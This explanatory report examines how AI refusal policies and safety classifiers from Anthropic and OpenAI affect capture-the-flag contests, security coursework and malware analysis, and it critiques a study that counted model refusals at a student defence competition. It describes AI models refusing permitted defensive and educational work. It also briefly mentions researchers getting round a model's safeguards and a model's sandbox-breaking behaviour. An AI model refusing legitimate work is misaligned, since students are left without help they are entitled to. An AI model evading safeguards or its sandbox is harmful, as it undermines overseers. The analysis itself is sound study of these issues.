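# How AI refusal policies treat security education, programming games and capture-the-flag work

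## The learning settings, and how an AI model comes to refuse

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), limit how much those models help with hacking. They train the models to decline some requests and run separate automated checks that block others. These limits are meant to hinder criminals, but they also affect students, because people learn computer security largely by attacking practice systems, taking unfamiliar programs apart and studying malicious code. A collateral refusal is a refusal, block or downgrade of a legitimate request, or in other words a false positive.

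### Contests and courses

The best-known setting is capture the flag (CTF), a security contest in which players look for hidden strings of text, called flags, by solving puzzles or breaking into practice systems. The DEF CON hacker conference has hosted a famous one since 1996. Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021), in *CTF Events*, a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency, examined 22 notable contests closely and ran statistics on 879 public ones. Most used a puzzle format that players call "Jeopardy", after the American quiz show. The organisers write a set of stand-alone challenges. Each consists of some files to download, a remote server to connect to, or both, and each yields a flag that the player submits for points. The usual categories are these:

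- Web: the player attacks a purpose-built website, for instance through a flaw in the way it passes visitors' input to its database.
- Cryptography: the player breaks a badly encrypted message, or recovers a secret key from a faulty implementation.
- Forensics: the player digs hidden data out of a damaged file, a copy of a computer's memory or a recording of network traffic.
- Reverse engineering: the player works out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code, and usually finds the flag somewhere inside it.
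- Exploitation of compiled programs, or "pwn" in players' slang: the player writes an exploit, meaning code or input that makes use of a flaw in software to do something its owner did not intend, and runs it against a program on the organisers' server.

A sixth category, "misc", holds whatever does not fit, and beginners often start there.

None of this is reserved for professionals. picoCTF (2025), a contest run by Carnegie Mellon University for middle and high school students, tells entrants that they must "reverse engineer, break, hack, decrypt" their way to a solution. It drew 10,460 teams in 2025, according to Anthropic, which entered Claude that year. The site also keeps more than 270 practice exercises open all year. Lyu, Dotson and colleagues (2026), in *CTF for education*, put reverse engineering at 20% of its challenges, web exploitation at 17% and exploitation of compiled programs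 at 13.5%. (Their shares for all the categories add up to 110%, so at least one is off, but the rough picture is clear enough: a good part of a school contest consists of attacking something.)

In an attack-and-defence contest, organisers set up servers with flaws, and each team tries to break into the servers it does not control while repairing the ones it does. Teams typically score points at regular intervals, and usually earn none for simply switching off a vulnerable service. Janse van Rensburg and Baker think this format is closer to real security work than the puzzles are, but harder on beginners, because a strong team can take over the servers early and lock everyone else out. In a student contest run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, teams design a system first and attack one another's designs in a separate, later phase.

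In collegiate defence contests, students play only the defender's side. The main American contest is the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (NCCDC). Under its *Rules and Requirements* (2025), a "blue team" of up to eight students keeps a network running while a "red team" of professional penetration testers (people paid to break into systems with the owner's permission) attacks it. The students score by keeping services up, keeping intruders out and finishing business tasks that arrive during the day. They can win back some of the points lost to a break-in by writing an incident report that covers the attacker's addresses, the passwords cracked, the damage and a plan for repair. The US Department of Energy also sponsors a contest, which its *2025 CyberForce Competition Expectations* (2026) describe as a workforce programme dating from 2016.

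Courses teach many of the same skills more slowly. In malware analysis, students take a malicious program and work out what it does and how to detect it. Reverse engineering classes teach the underlying skill of reading compiled code and following it as it runs, using both harmless and malicious programs. Programming games are a smaller, related setting. In Core War, a 1984 game, players write small programs designed to stop each other inside a simulated computer.

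### What makes the work lawful, and why a request does not show it

Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, note that people first valued CTFs as legal places to practise attack and defence. They are legal mainly because the contest organisers provide machines for participants to attack. Breaking into a computer without the owner's permission is generally a crime.

Competition rules limit this permission. Under picoCTF's *Competition Rules*, the scoring server, other players and any machine not designated as a target are off limits. US Cyber Games' *Season VI, US Cyber Open CTFs* restricts players to targets and programs within the challenge. In the collegiate defence contest, a team may examine its own systems freely, but a single offensive act against anything outside its assigned network means immediate disqualification.

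Technical measures help contain attacks. Organisers of attack-and-defence events usually give players access through a virtual private network, which keeps hostile traffic away from the open internet, though Janse van Rensburg and Baker warn that players must still be careful what they target. For practice at home, Lyu and colleagues recommend virtual machines or containers, which are sealed-off computers simulated in software, because installing deliberately vulnerable services directly on a student's laptop is unsafe.

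The other safeguard is that the answers are already known. A puzzle's author planted the flaw and knows the flag, so a correct solution exposes nobody and can be marked automatically. A report hosted by the Dutch cybersecurity centre NCSC compares puzzle-style CTFs to written exams because the student either produces the right answer or does not. Some expert contests lack this safeguard because they invite players to find unknown flaws in real, widely used software.

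Almost none of this reaches an AI model. A student might paste in part of a compiled program, say that it crashes on long input, and ask how to turn the crash into control of the machine. An attacker with a stolen copy of a company's software could send the same words. Good teaching makes the resemblance closer, because organisers want realism. Exploitation puzzles imitate attacks on real services and sometimes use real software with a known flaw, and the targets in attack-and-defence events look and behave like ordinary servers. Lyu and colleagues describe the typical attack-based contest as surveying the target, scanning it for weaknesses, gaining access and then raising one's privileges, which is the same order an intruder would follow.

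Security people call such knowledge dual use because it is useful to both defenders and attackers of systems. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for the launch of its GPT-5.3-Codex model in early 2026, calls cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use" and lists penetration testing and malware analysis among the examples. According to Anthropic's account of the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, legitimate work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authorisation. A student can say that the target belongs to a contest, but anyone else can easily make the same claim.

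Some dual-use answers help an attacker much less than others. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning what a person can do with AI help beyond what they could do with the other tools and information open to them. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A model that found the flaw before anyone else could would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift, but finding it today provides none because every scanner already detects it. By that standard, answering a beginner's question about a textbook database flaw provides very little uplift, even if the question sounds alarming. Help with the hardest exploitation puzzles may provide more, because the technique itself may be new.

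### Where a refusal can arise

A student who gets no help, or worse help than expected, may have run into any of several mechanisms that look alike to the user.

The first is the model's own training. Developers train a model to decline certain requests, and it then refuses them in an ordinary reply. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials. Refusals can also depend on the user, so two students could send the same question to the same model and get different answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, explains that OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

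The second mechanism is a safety classifier, an automated system separate from the model that checks requests and answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. It can act before the model has written anything or cut an answer off halfway. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, two of the company's current models, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, and not only the user's latest message. A student might therefore ask a harmless question and still trigger a block because of the challenge file attached to it.

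Anyone counting refusals has to distinguish a classifier block from a refusal by the model itself. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for programmers, that both reach the programmer's software labelled "refusal", and that a further field, when present, names the classifier responsible. They also say that Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards for robustness first, so harmless technical work sometimes triggers them.

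A block need not leave the student with nothing. Under fallback, the system passes the blocked request to a weaker model. In Anthropic's apps this happens by default on Opus 5 and 5.5, and for cybersecurity it runs as follows:

1. A classifier flags the request.
2. The system runs the same request again on the older Claude Opus 4.8, in the same conversation.
3. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered.
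4. The conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back.
5. Switching back may set off the classifier again, since the original request is still part of the conversation.

The older model has its own safeguards and may also block the request. Programmers who use Anthropic's API have to turn fallback on themselves, and if they don't, the blocked request fails. If fallback is on and the block comes before the first word of a streamed answer, the stream contains no marker of it, according to Bricken and colleagues. The programmer has to check the usage record to learn that a weaker model answered. A student using a study tool built on Claude could therefore get a weaker model's answer without knowing it.

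Account restrictions have the widest effect because they outlast the request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how they work for software that calls its most cyber-capable models. The company's systems look for suspicious activity in a customer's traffic, and past a certain threshold OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model. If the customer has given each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. If not, the whole organisation may lose access. The page mentions a seven-day period and says anyone who needs access back sooner can appeal to support. If a university ran a security course through a single account without identifiers, a few students' exploitation homework could shut out the class for a week.

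Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, are subject to one more check. With Astra, OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can halt a task midway. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the company's extra checks can "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", including defensive security work and long-running tasks with no obvious link to security.

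### Missed attacks against collateral refusals

A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which requests are blocked.

Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. The classifier catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 2% of the other 99,900, or 1,998 requests. Even with these low error rates, only 95 of its 2,093 blocks, about 4.5%, stop anything malicious, so it blocks about 21 legitimate requests for every malicious one.

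This happens more because attackers are rare than because the classifier is weak. If 1,000 of the 100,000 requests were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, about 32% of the blocked requests would be real attacks.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The figures below are invented too.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious share of all blocks |
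|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser (catches 85%, blocks 1% of the rest) | 85 | 15 | 999 | 7.8% |
| As above (95%, 2%) | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Stricter (99%, 5%) | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

As the setting gets stricter, each additional attack caught comes with more collateral refusals. Moving from the looser setting to the middle one catches ten more attacks and adds 999 collateral refusals, or about 100 per extra attack. Moving from the middle setting to the stricter one catches four more attacks and adds 2,997 collateral refusals, or about 750 per extra attack.

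Whether 750 is too many depends on what a missed attack would do. It is far too many if the result would only have been a textbook exploit that any search engine returns, but a developer might well accept it if the result would have been a working attack on a hospital's systems. A low share of malicious requests among those blocked therefore does not by itself prove that the threshold is wrong. Anthropic openly accepts this trade-off and blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that after outside researchers found a way around the model's safeguards in June 2026, the company trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

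The overall rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. Classifiers for cyber misuse react to security content, so their mistakes are unlikely to fall evenly. If 3,000 of the legitimate requests in the middle setting are security coursework, and half of the 1,998 wrongful blocks fall on them, a third of the coursework requests are blocked, compared with about one in a hundred of the other legitimate requests. OpenAI expected its early-2026 safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic". That can be true of traffic as a whole even if a reverse engineering class is blocked regularly.

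## What the written policies allow and block

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for security work. Anthropic sorts requests by the kind of activity involved, while OpenAI mainly sorts users and lets those it has checked do more. Neither company's rules have an entry for capture-the-flag contests, so a student has to work out which of the other entries applies.

Published rules are better evidence of what a company means to block than of what happens to a particular homework question, because a classifier doesn't check requests against a list. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes two stages. First, a probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and flags any traffic related to cybersecurity. A separate AI model then examines the flagged traffic, and its verdict combined with the probe's determines whether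 the traffic is blocked. Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges, with extra weight on long agent tasks, since those make widespread abuse possible. The classifiers can therefore block a permitted request that resembles the training examples.

### Anthropic's four categories

The most detailed rules are in a list that Anthropic published in mid-2026, after it put Claude Fable 5 back into service. The list has four categories of use, from the most dangerous to the safest. Anthropic says the list describes how it currently intends its cyber classifiers to behave, and expects to revise it.

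Prohibited use is help that offers far more to attackers than to defenders. It includes ransomware, denial-of-service attacks, sabotage of power or water systems, techniques for hiding from antivirus software, and moving stolen data off its owner's machines. The ban on malware matters most for teaching. Anthropic intends to block help with developing, improving, modifying or debugging malware, including trojans, backdoors, worms and spyware. The company acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evasion, but blocks them because they are common in real attacks and can do so much harm. It makes no exception for an isolated lab. If a course asks students to write a toy backdoor and then detect it, writing the backdoor falls under this ban.

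Anthropic classifies most of the attacking that students do in contests as high-risk dual use. The category includes hacking in general, penetration testing, bug bounties (rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws), password attacks, bypassing logins, gaining higher privileges on a machine, moving from one machine to the next, and developing exploits. Anthropic accepts that security professionals do this work every day, but it expects to block such work on Fable 5 until it has better controls for limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate.

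Anthropic treats finding flaws more leniently than exploiting them. It argues that defenders gain more from learning what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. But an attacker can sometimes build an exploit from a public report, or from the patch that repaired the flaw, so Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A request to find a flaw counts as low-risk dual use if other widely available models could find the same flaw. If finding it would normally take a top expert, Anthropic calls the work "high-uplift vulnerability finding" and aims to block it. Under this policy, a flaw that a teacher planted for beginners would easily count as low-risk, but one in a hard final-round puzzle might not. Because the classification depends on what other models can do at the time, the same puzzle could change category within months.

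Low-risk dual use also includes scanning publicly accessible systems, gathering public information about networks or people, and testing encryption protocols for research. Anthropic expects to allow many such requests, though it says it blocks "a large fraction" of them.

The benign use category lists "certifications and education", questions about historical vulnerabilities, and discussion of practices that schools teach or textbooks describe. It also includes secure coding, repairing known flaws, log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering. The classifiers are not supposed to block any of this, and Anthropic regards any block as a likely false positive.

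A single contest can therefore span most of the list. Forensics puzzles are much like log analysis, which is listed as benign. Cryptography puzzles are closest to testing encryption protocols, which is listed as low-risk. Web attacks and the exploitation of compiled programs fall under high-risk dual use. A student could get good help in the first hour of a contest and very little in the next, even though the purpose of the work hasn't changed.

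### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block more than what it considers dangerous, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The harmless or nearly harmless requests this blocks make up what Anthropic calls the safety margin. Most of the margin is low-risk dual use, with some benign use. Anthropic can widen or narrow the margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

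In June 2026, outside researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the case suggests what the margin contains. Anthropic found that the model had done only routine defensive work for them, including one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Every other model the company tried, even the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, so the uplift was close to nil. Anthropic described it as a borderline case, one of the tasks that its safeguards block out of caution even though they are unlikely to be dangerous.

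It matters to a student whether a refusal comes from a rule or from the margin, because Anthropic could narrow the margin without changing its policy. A narrower margin would probably let through a question about what the output of a network scan means, but not a request for an exploit, which a rule blocks.

### Fable, Mythos and the changes since mid-2026

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos, the two names for the company's most capable model, are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and users have to apply for it. When Fable blocks a request for an exploit, it does so because anyone can use it, not because the model is unable to write one.

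When its classifiers flag a request, Fable 5.1 also falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 in most interfaces. The classifiers fired so consistently in Anthropic's tests of hacking ability that the company considers Fable 5.1 nearly identical to Opus 4.8 at hacking. A student who asks Fable 5.1 about an exploitation puzzle therefore gets help from the older Opus 4.8 or no help at all.

The main policy change concerns source code, the text that programmers write. Claude Opus 5 was the first model on which Anthropic permitted searching source code for vulnerabilities at every access level; its other safeguards matched Fable 5's. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September 2026. On both models, Anthropic still blocks searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form that a computer runs, because it reasons that attackers often lack the source code and defenders usually have it. The company acknowledges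 that some people have innocent reasons to look for flaws in compiled programs.

Contest players are among those people. If the organisers hand out the source code, Fable 5.1 may help a player find the flaw but will not help exploit it. If they hand out only a compiled program, Fable is blocked from helping with either step.

Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. It still expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 produced at launch, though more than with Opus 5. Part of the improvement presumably comes from the new rule, which no longer blocks searches for flaws in source code. The company also reports fewer mistaken blocks on secure coding, patching, incident response and defensive configuration, but it measured this on sessions that an AI grader had judged purely defensive. That sample would exclude a student learning to attack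 a practice server, so the result is only weak evidence that a class on exploitation would see fewer refusals.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the model still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, although Anthropic counted about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with 5.1 in early testing. Because those two prohibitions did not change, many of the blocks that disappeared were probably never required by the policy.

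In between, Anthropic rewrote the rules for users it has verified. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated on 6 October 2026, replaces a single level of access with three:

- Defense Access is for security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing rules that detect attacks, and checking reported vulnerabilities.
- Red Team Access is for authorised penetration testing, imitating known attackers, building offensive tools and developing exploits.
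- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and for research into the most severe techniques.

Some activity stays off limits in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and any request that states a malicious intent.

### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI sells its security products under the name Daybreak. In its help pages, OpenAI describes three levels of safeguards and the work each is for:

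- Standard safeguards apply to anyone without Daybreak approval. They suit secure software development, including code review, patching and threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system), along with general defensive work.
- Daybreak Blue is for defenders who need more: sorting reported vulnerabilities by urgency, malware analysis, detecting attacks, responding to incidents and checking that patches work.
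- Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments that the system's owner has authorised, and for controlled vulnerability research. Approved organisations can also use specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for exploit development, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026 with tight default limits because OpenAI had judged it the first of its models to reach a "Critical" level of hacking ability. The general version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that show a flaw is real, as Campus Technology reported in *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports this, reporting that in OpenAI's tests Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept tasks under standard safeguards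 and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming tasks, in which the model plays the attacker to test a defence, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Two days before the release, OpenAI had warned that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

Blue currently helps a security class much less on Astra than those figures suggest. According to OpenAI's help pages, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models, but on Astra it does so only inside a workspace or API organisation that also has Red approval. Only Red reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Two students with the same Blue approval could therefore get different answers because one chose a newer model. Approval at any level takes effect only when someone enables Daybreak for the request.

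OpenAI adds restrictions that depend on patterns of use. For users outside its verified access programme, a monitoring system on Astra blocks large-scale automated vulnerability research and the development of exploits that chain several flaws together. Repeated attempts at chaining may lead OpenAI to review an account, and if it rates the account as higher risk, Astra refuses most dual-use help. Hard exploitation puzzles can require such chaining, so a student who works through a set of them might produce the same pattern. The company acknowledges that enforcement by account is "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

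### Nine classroom tasks under both sets of rules

The table below matches common exercises to the rules as of early December 2026. Where no rule names an exercise, the table lists the closest rule, and that match is a matter of interpretation.

| Classroom task | Claude Fable, general access | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a well-known type of flaw | Benign (education) | No entry; nearest is general defensive work under standard safeguards |
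| Finding and repairing a flaw in source code | Allowed since Fable 5.1 | Standard safeguards (code review, patching) |
| Finding a flaw in a compiled program | Blocked | No entry; nearest is vulnerability research under Daybreak Red |
| Writing an exploit for a practice program | High-risk dual use, blocked | Astra refuses under standard safeguards; Blue or Red relaxes this, depending on the model |
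| Breaking into a practice network | High-risk dual use, blocked | Daybreak Red (authorised assessments) |
| Working out what a malware sample does | Benign in the mid-2026 list; under Defense Access in October | Daybreak Blue |
| Writing simple malware, or modifying a sample | Prohibited use | No entry at any level |
| Reading logs and reporting an incident | Benign in the mid-2026 list; incident response also under Defense Access | General defensive work under standard safeguards; incident response under Blue |
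| Writing a Core War program | No entry; nearest is debugging, which is benign | No entry |

Both companies let ordinary users review and repair source code, and both allow work on exploits and break-ins only for users they have verified. They nearly agree on malware analysis, which each now lists as a purpose of its first verified level.

Core War is a small hobby, and neither set of rules mentions it. Anthropic excludes "game modding and cheating" from the scope of its cyber classifiers, but that presumably means tampering with commercial video games. Nothing in the published rules forbids writing a program to disable another program inside a simulator. The policy text doesn't show whether a classifier can distinguish such a program from malware in practice.

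### Where the entries conflict

An exploitation puzzle is both education and exploit development. Anthropic lists education as benign and exploit development as high-risk, but gives no rule for a request that is both. The categories overlap because most entries are activities, while "certifications and education" is a purpose that almost any activity on the list can serve.

In practice, a contest request for a working exploit would probably be blocked, because Anthropic intends to block high-risk work until it can better confirm who is asking, and the safety margin favours only requests that look clearly safe. If that reading is right, the education entry covers learning about attacks, such as how a type of flaw arises or what a certification exam expects, but not carrying them out, which is much of what contests are for.

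Two Anthropic documents treat malware analysis differently. The mid-2026 list calls malware reverse engineering benign, so a student shouldn't need special permission for it, but the October help page lists malware analysis among the uses for Defense Access. The two can be reconciled, because Anthropic offers verification as a way to work with fewer interruptions and doesn't say that everyone else must avoid malware. Incident response also appears in both documents. But the help page's examples of what users can do without verification are reviewing code, patching known issues and sorting security alerts, and they don't mention malware. A student whose question about a sample gets blocked can't tell from these documents whether the classifier made a mistake or whether Anthropic now expects malware students to apply.

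The wording of the malware ban makes this worse because it covers "debugging" malware, by which Anthropic presumably means getting a faulty malicious program to work. Analysts also use the word for running a sample step by step in a debugger to see what it does, which is a normal part of the reverse engineering that Anthropic calls benign. An analyst may also need to patch a sample before it will run in a lab, and patching is modification. A teacher could easily tell these cases apart, but the list has no criteria that a classifier could use to do so.

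It is also unclear how far verification loosens the ban. Anthropic does not include writing malware among the activities it forbids in every tier, and Red Team Access covers "offensive tool development", which in professional use can mean programs that behave much like malware. The mid-2026 list prohibited such programs outright.

Reverse engineering of harmless programs has no entry of its own. Anthropic names only malware reverse engineering as benign, and separately blocks the search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Taken literally, these rules let a student ask what a real piece of spyware does, but not where the flaw is in a small program that a teacher compiled for the class. The distinction makes some sense for real software, because understanding spyware mostly helps defenders and a new flaw in a compiled program can help an attacker, but it doesn't suit a practice program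 that nobody relies on. The rules also don't clearly cover ordinary reverse engineering puzzles, where the player is looking for a hidden flag rather than a vulnerability.

OpenAI's safeguards block some work that its policy allows. Its Cyber Abuse Policy, which Daybreak users must accept, counts dual-use work as abuse when someone does it with malicious intent, "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". A student who attacks a contest server within the organisers' rules does none of these things, but Astra's standard safeguards still block requests to write the exploit.

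## Refusals counted in a student defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) counted how often AI models refused students' requests at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. As far as they know, nobody had collected such data from a sanctioned contest before.

Their dataset holds 2,390 single-turn conversations, each with one request and one reply. Since every request came from a sanctioned defence contest, the authors treat them all as legitimate and every refusal as a mistake. That is a reasonable starting point, although at least one request asks for an attack tool to train with, not for help with defence. Two of the authors, Dan Borges and Alex Levinson, were members of the 2026 red team that attacked the competing teams, according to The Star's *AI and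 humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026).

### Design and results

Three models from 2024 wrote the replies: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the authors label "safety-focused", OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download and run. A script then searched each reply for set phrases, such as statements of inability, references to policy and warnings about misuse, and counted any reply with at least one match as a refusal. The authors distinguish flat refusals, refusals with an explanation, and vague answers that avoid usable detail, but they combine all three into one figure.

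The researchers also sorted the requests by keyword. They looked for eleven attack words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and for authorisation claims, which they recognised by phrases such as "blue team", "CTF" and "competition". They assigned requests to eight defensive tasks as well.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
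| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With an attack word | 30.5% |
| Without an attack word | 11.2% |
| With an authorisation claim | 21.8% |
| Without an authorisation claim | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

About one reply in eight (12.2%) counted as a refusal in the paper. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a blog post about the study, Campbell (2026) calls these "outright" refusals and says the rate would be higher if vague answers were included. The paper's figure is supposed to include them already, but the published phrase list would not reliably catch them, so nobody knows how many there were.

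The paper omits basic facts about the data, including the year of the contest and how the students accessed the models. NCCDC's 2026 rules allow only internet resources that are free and open to every team. If the same rule applied to the contest in the paper, students could not have used paid chatbot subscriptions, and someone may have supplied a tool for them.

It is also unclear whether all three models received the same requests. The simple average of their refusal rates is 12.1%, so each model probably wrote about a third of the replies. If they all received the same requests, the 2,390 conversations contain only about 800 different requests, and the significance tests, which treat every conversation as independent, overstate how certain the results are. If the requests differed, some of the gap between Claude and Llama may come from students asking them different things.

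### How far to trust the refusal detector

Three of the paper's authors checked the detector by reading 200 replies. They agreed well with one another and took the majority verdict as correct. The detector matched that verdict 80% of the time, but it flagged 50% of the replies as refusals, while the human readers found 35%. Therefore, 35 of the 100 replies it flagged were not refusals, and it missed 5 refusals among the other 100.

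Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, which may well be wrong. They describe the 200 replies as a random sample, but the detector flagged only 12.2% of the whole dataset, so a plain random draw would have contained about 24 flagged replies instead of 100. Presumably the authors picked equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies. If so, the refusals that the detector missed matter a great deal, because the full dataset has so many more unflagged replies:

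- Of the 291 flagged replies, 65% would be real refusals, or about 189.
- Of the 2,099 unflagged replies, 5% would be missed refusals, or about 105.

That makes 294 refusals, or 12.3%, almost exactly the published figure. But the second estimate is based on only five replies, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 18%.

The comparisons between groups of requests are less reliable than the total. If a third of the flagged replies are false alarms, their distribution affects the comparisons, and they probably occur mostly in answers full of security advice. The phrase list includes "potentially malicious", so a helpful reply that told a student to block potentially malicious traffic would count as a refusal.

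This might explain the oddest number in the table, the 43.8% for system hardening. Hardening means switching off unneeded services and tightening settings, which is about as defensive as security work gets. The authors point out that malware analysis and vulnerability assessment require students to discuss attacks, but that hardly applies to hardening. The text doesn't give the number of requests behind each task's percentage. The task labels are also crude, since a request containing the word "virus" is counted as malware analysis even if the student only wants to install a virus scanner.

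### Attack words or meaning

The models refused requests with attack words 2.72 times as often as the rest. The authors compared all the requests that happened to contain an attack word with all the others, and a student who writes "payload" is probably asking for something different from one who asks about a firewall rule. The abstract calls the other requests "semantically equivalent neutral requests", but they were not matched versions of the same requests without the attack words. The paper reports no result from a test that changed only those words.

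The group of requests with attack words is also small. The published percentages and test statistic fit a group of about 118 requests, of which the models refused 36. That leaves 255 refusals, or 88% of the total, for requests that contained none of the eleven words.

The authors then examined what best predicts a refusal. They turned each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They trained one predictor on the embeddings and others on features such as attack words and authorisation claims, then tested them all on requests held back from training.

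They scored each predictor by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The embeddings alone reached 0.827, while attack words and authorisation claims together reached 0.572. Knowing which model had responded gave 0.623, and the task category gave 0.569.

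The authors infer from this that the models react more to the overall meaning of a request than to single words. They also looked at the ten requests closest in meaning to each request. The models had refused 32.7% of the neighbours of a refused request, compared with 12.3% of the neighbours of an answered one.

The poor score for keywords is consistent with the 2.72, because it mostly reflects how rare the attack words are. In about 84% of random pairs, neither request contains one, so a predictor that uses only those words does no better than chance on them. By that arithmetic, attack words alone would get an AUC of about 0.54 and explain few refusals overall, even though requests containing them are refused nearly three times as often.

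The 0.827 result has weaknesses too. If the same request went to all three models, copies may have ended up in both the training and the test data, which would inflate the figure. An embedding also reflects the words in a text, so the test can't cleanly separate meaning from vocabulary. The dataset contains no harmful requests, so it can't show that the refused ones lie close to harmful ones. The authors leave open what the boundary represents. In a blog post, Campbell nevertheless blames "lexical cues", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own prediction test.

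### Why a claim of authorisation might backfire

Students who indicated that their work was authorised were refused almost twice as often as those who did not (21.8% against 11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive and lead to closer scrutiny. Models may also have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign, because people who try to trick them often make the same claims.

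A simpler possibility is that people tend to explain themselves when a request looks bad. Students have more reason to mention the contest when they ask for something that resembles an attack than when they ask how to read a log. Some may also have added the claim when they tried again in a new conversation after a refusal. In both cases, the claim would be correlated with refusals without causing them.

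When the authors had the claims removed from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that selection is not the whole explanation. However, they report no control in which they sent the original wording again.

The category is loosely defined. Phrases such as "our network" count as authorisation signals, as does any use of the word "authorized", even in a request to list a server's authorised users. The paper reports a 50% refusal rate for requests with both an attack word and a claim, the highest in the dataset. Judging from the percentages, this was almost certainly five refusals out of ten requests. At the 28.7% rate for attack words without a claim, about three of the ten would have been refused.

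Evidence from newer models points the other way. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on web-security tasks. When asked afterwards why they had gone ahead, the models often cited the authorisation stated in the request. Such after-the-fact explanations are weak evidence of what caused a decision, and an agent with tools differs from a chatbot answering one question. Still, a student can't assume from the competition study that mentioning the contest will make a 2026 model more likely to refuse.

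Anyone can make such claims, so developers have good reason to give them little weight. But counting a claim against the user would make sense only if attackers made them more often than honest users do. The competition data can't show whether they do, because every participant was a student.

### The missing comparison with team scores

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals slow defenders down while attackers use models without safeguards. They didn't measure either effect. Their methods section describes a Spearman correlation between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, which would show whether teams with higher refusal rates tended to score lower. The paper doesn't report the result, so it contains no evidence that refusals lowered any team's score.

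The comparison might not have been informative in any case. The 2026 final had ten student teams, and with that few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Stronger teams may also ask harder questions and so get more refusals.

The authors worry most about autonomous agents, which may have no person to rephrase a refused request and could leave a system exposed while reporting that the job is done. Anthropic provided a partial test in April 2026, when it entered a team of up to 32 AI agents in the same contest. The team finished seventh of eleven, The Star reported, so any refusals did not stop it from beating four student teams. However, Anthropic arranged the entry and may have relaxed the safeguards for it.

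### Earlier benchmarks and newer models

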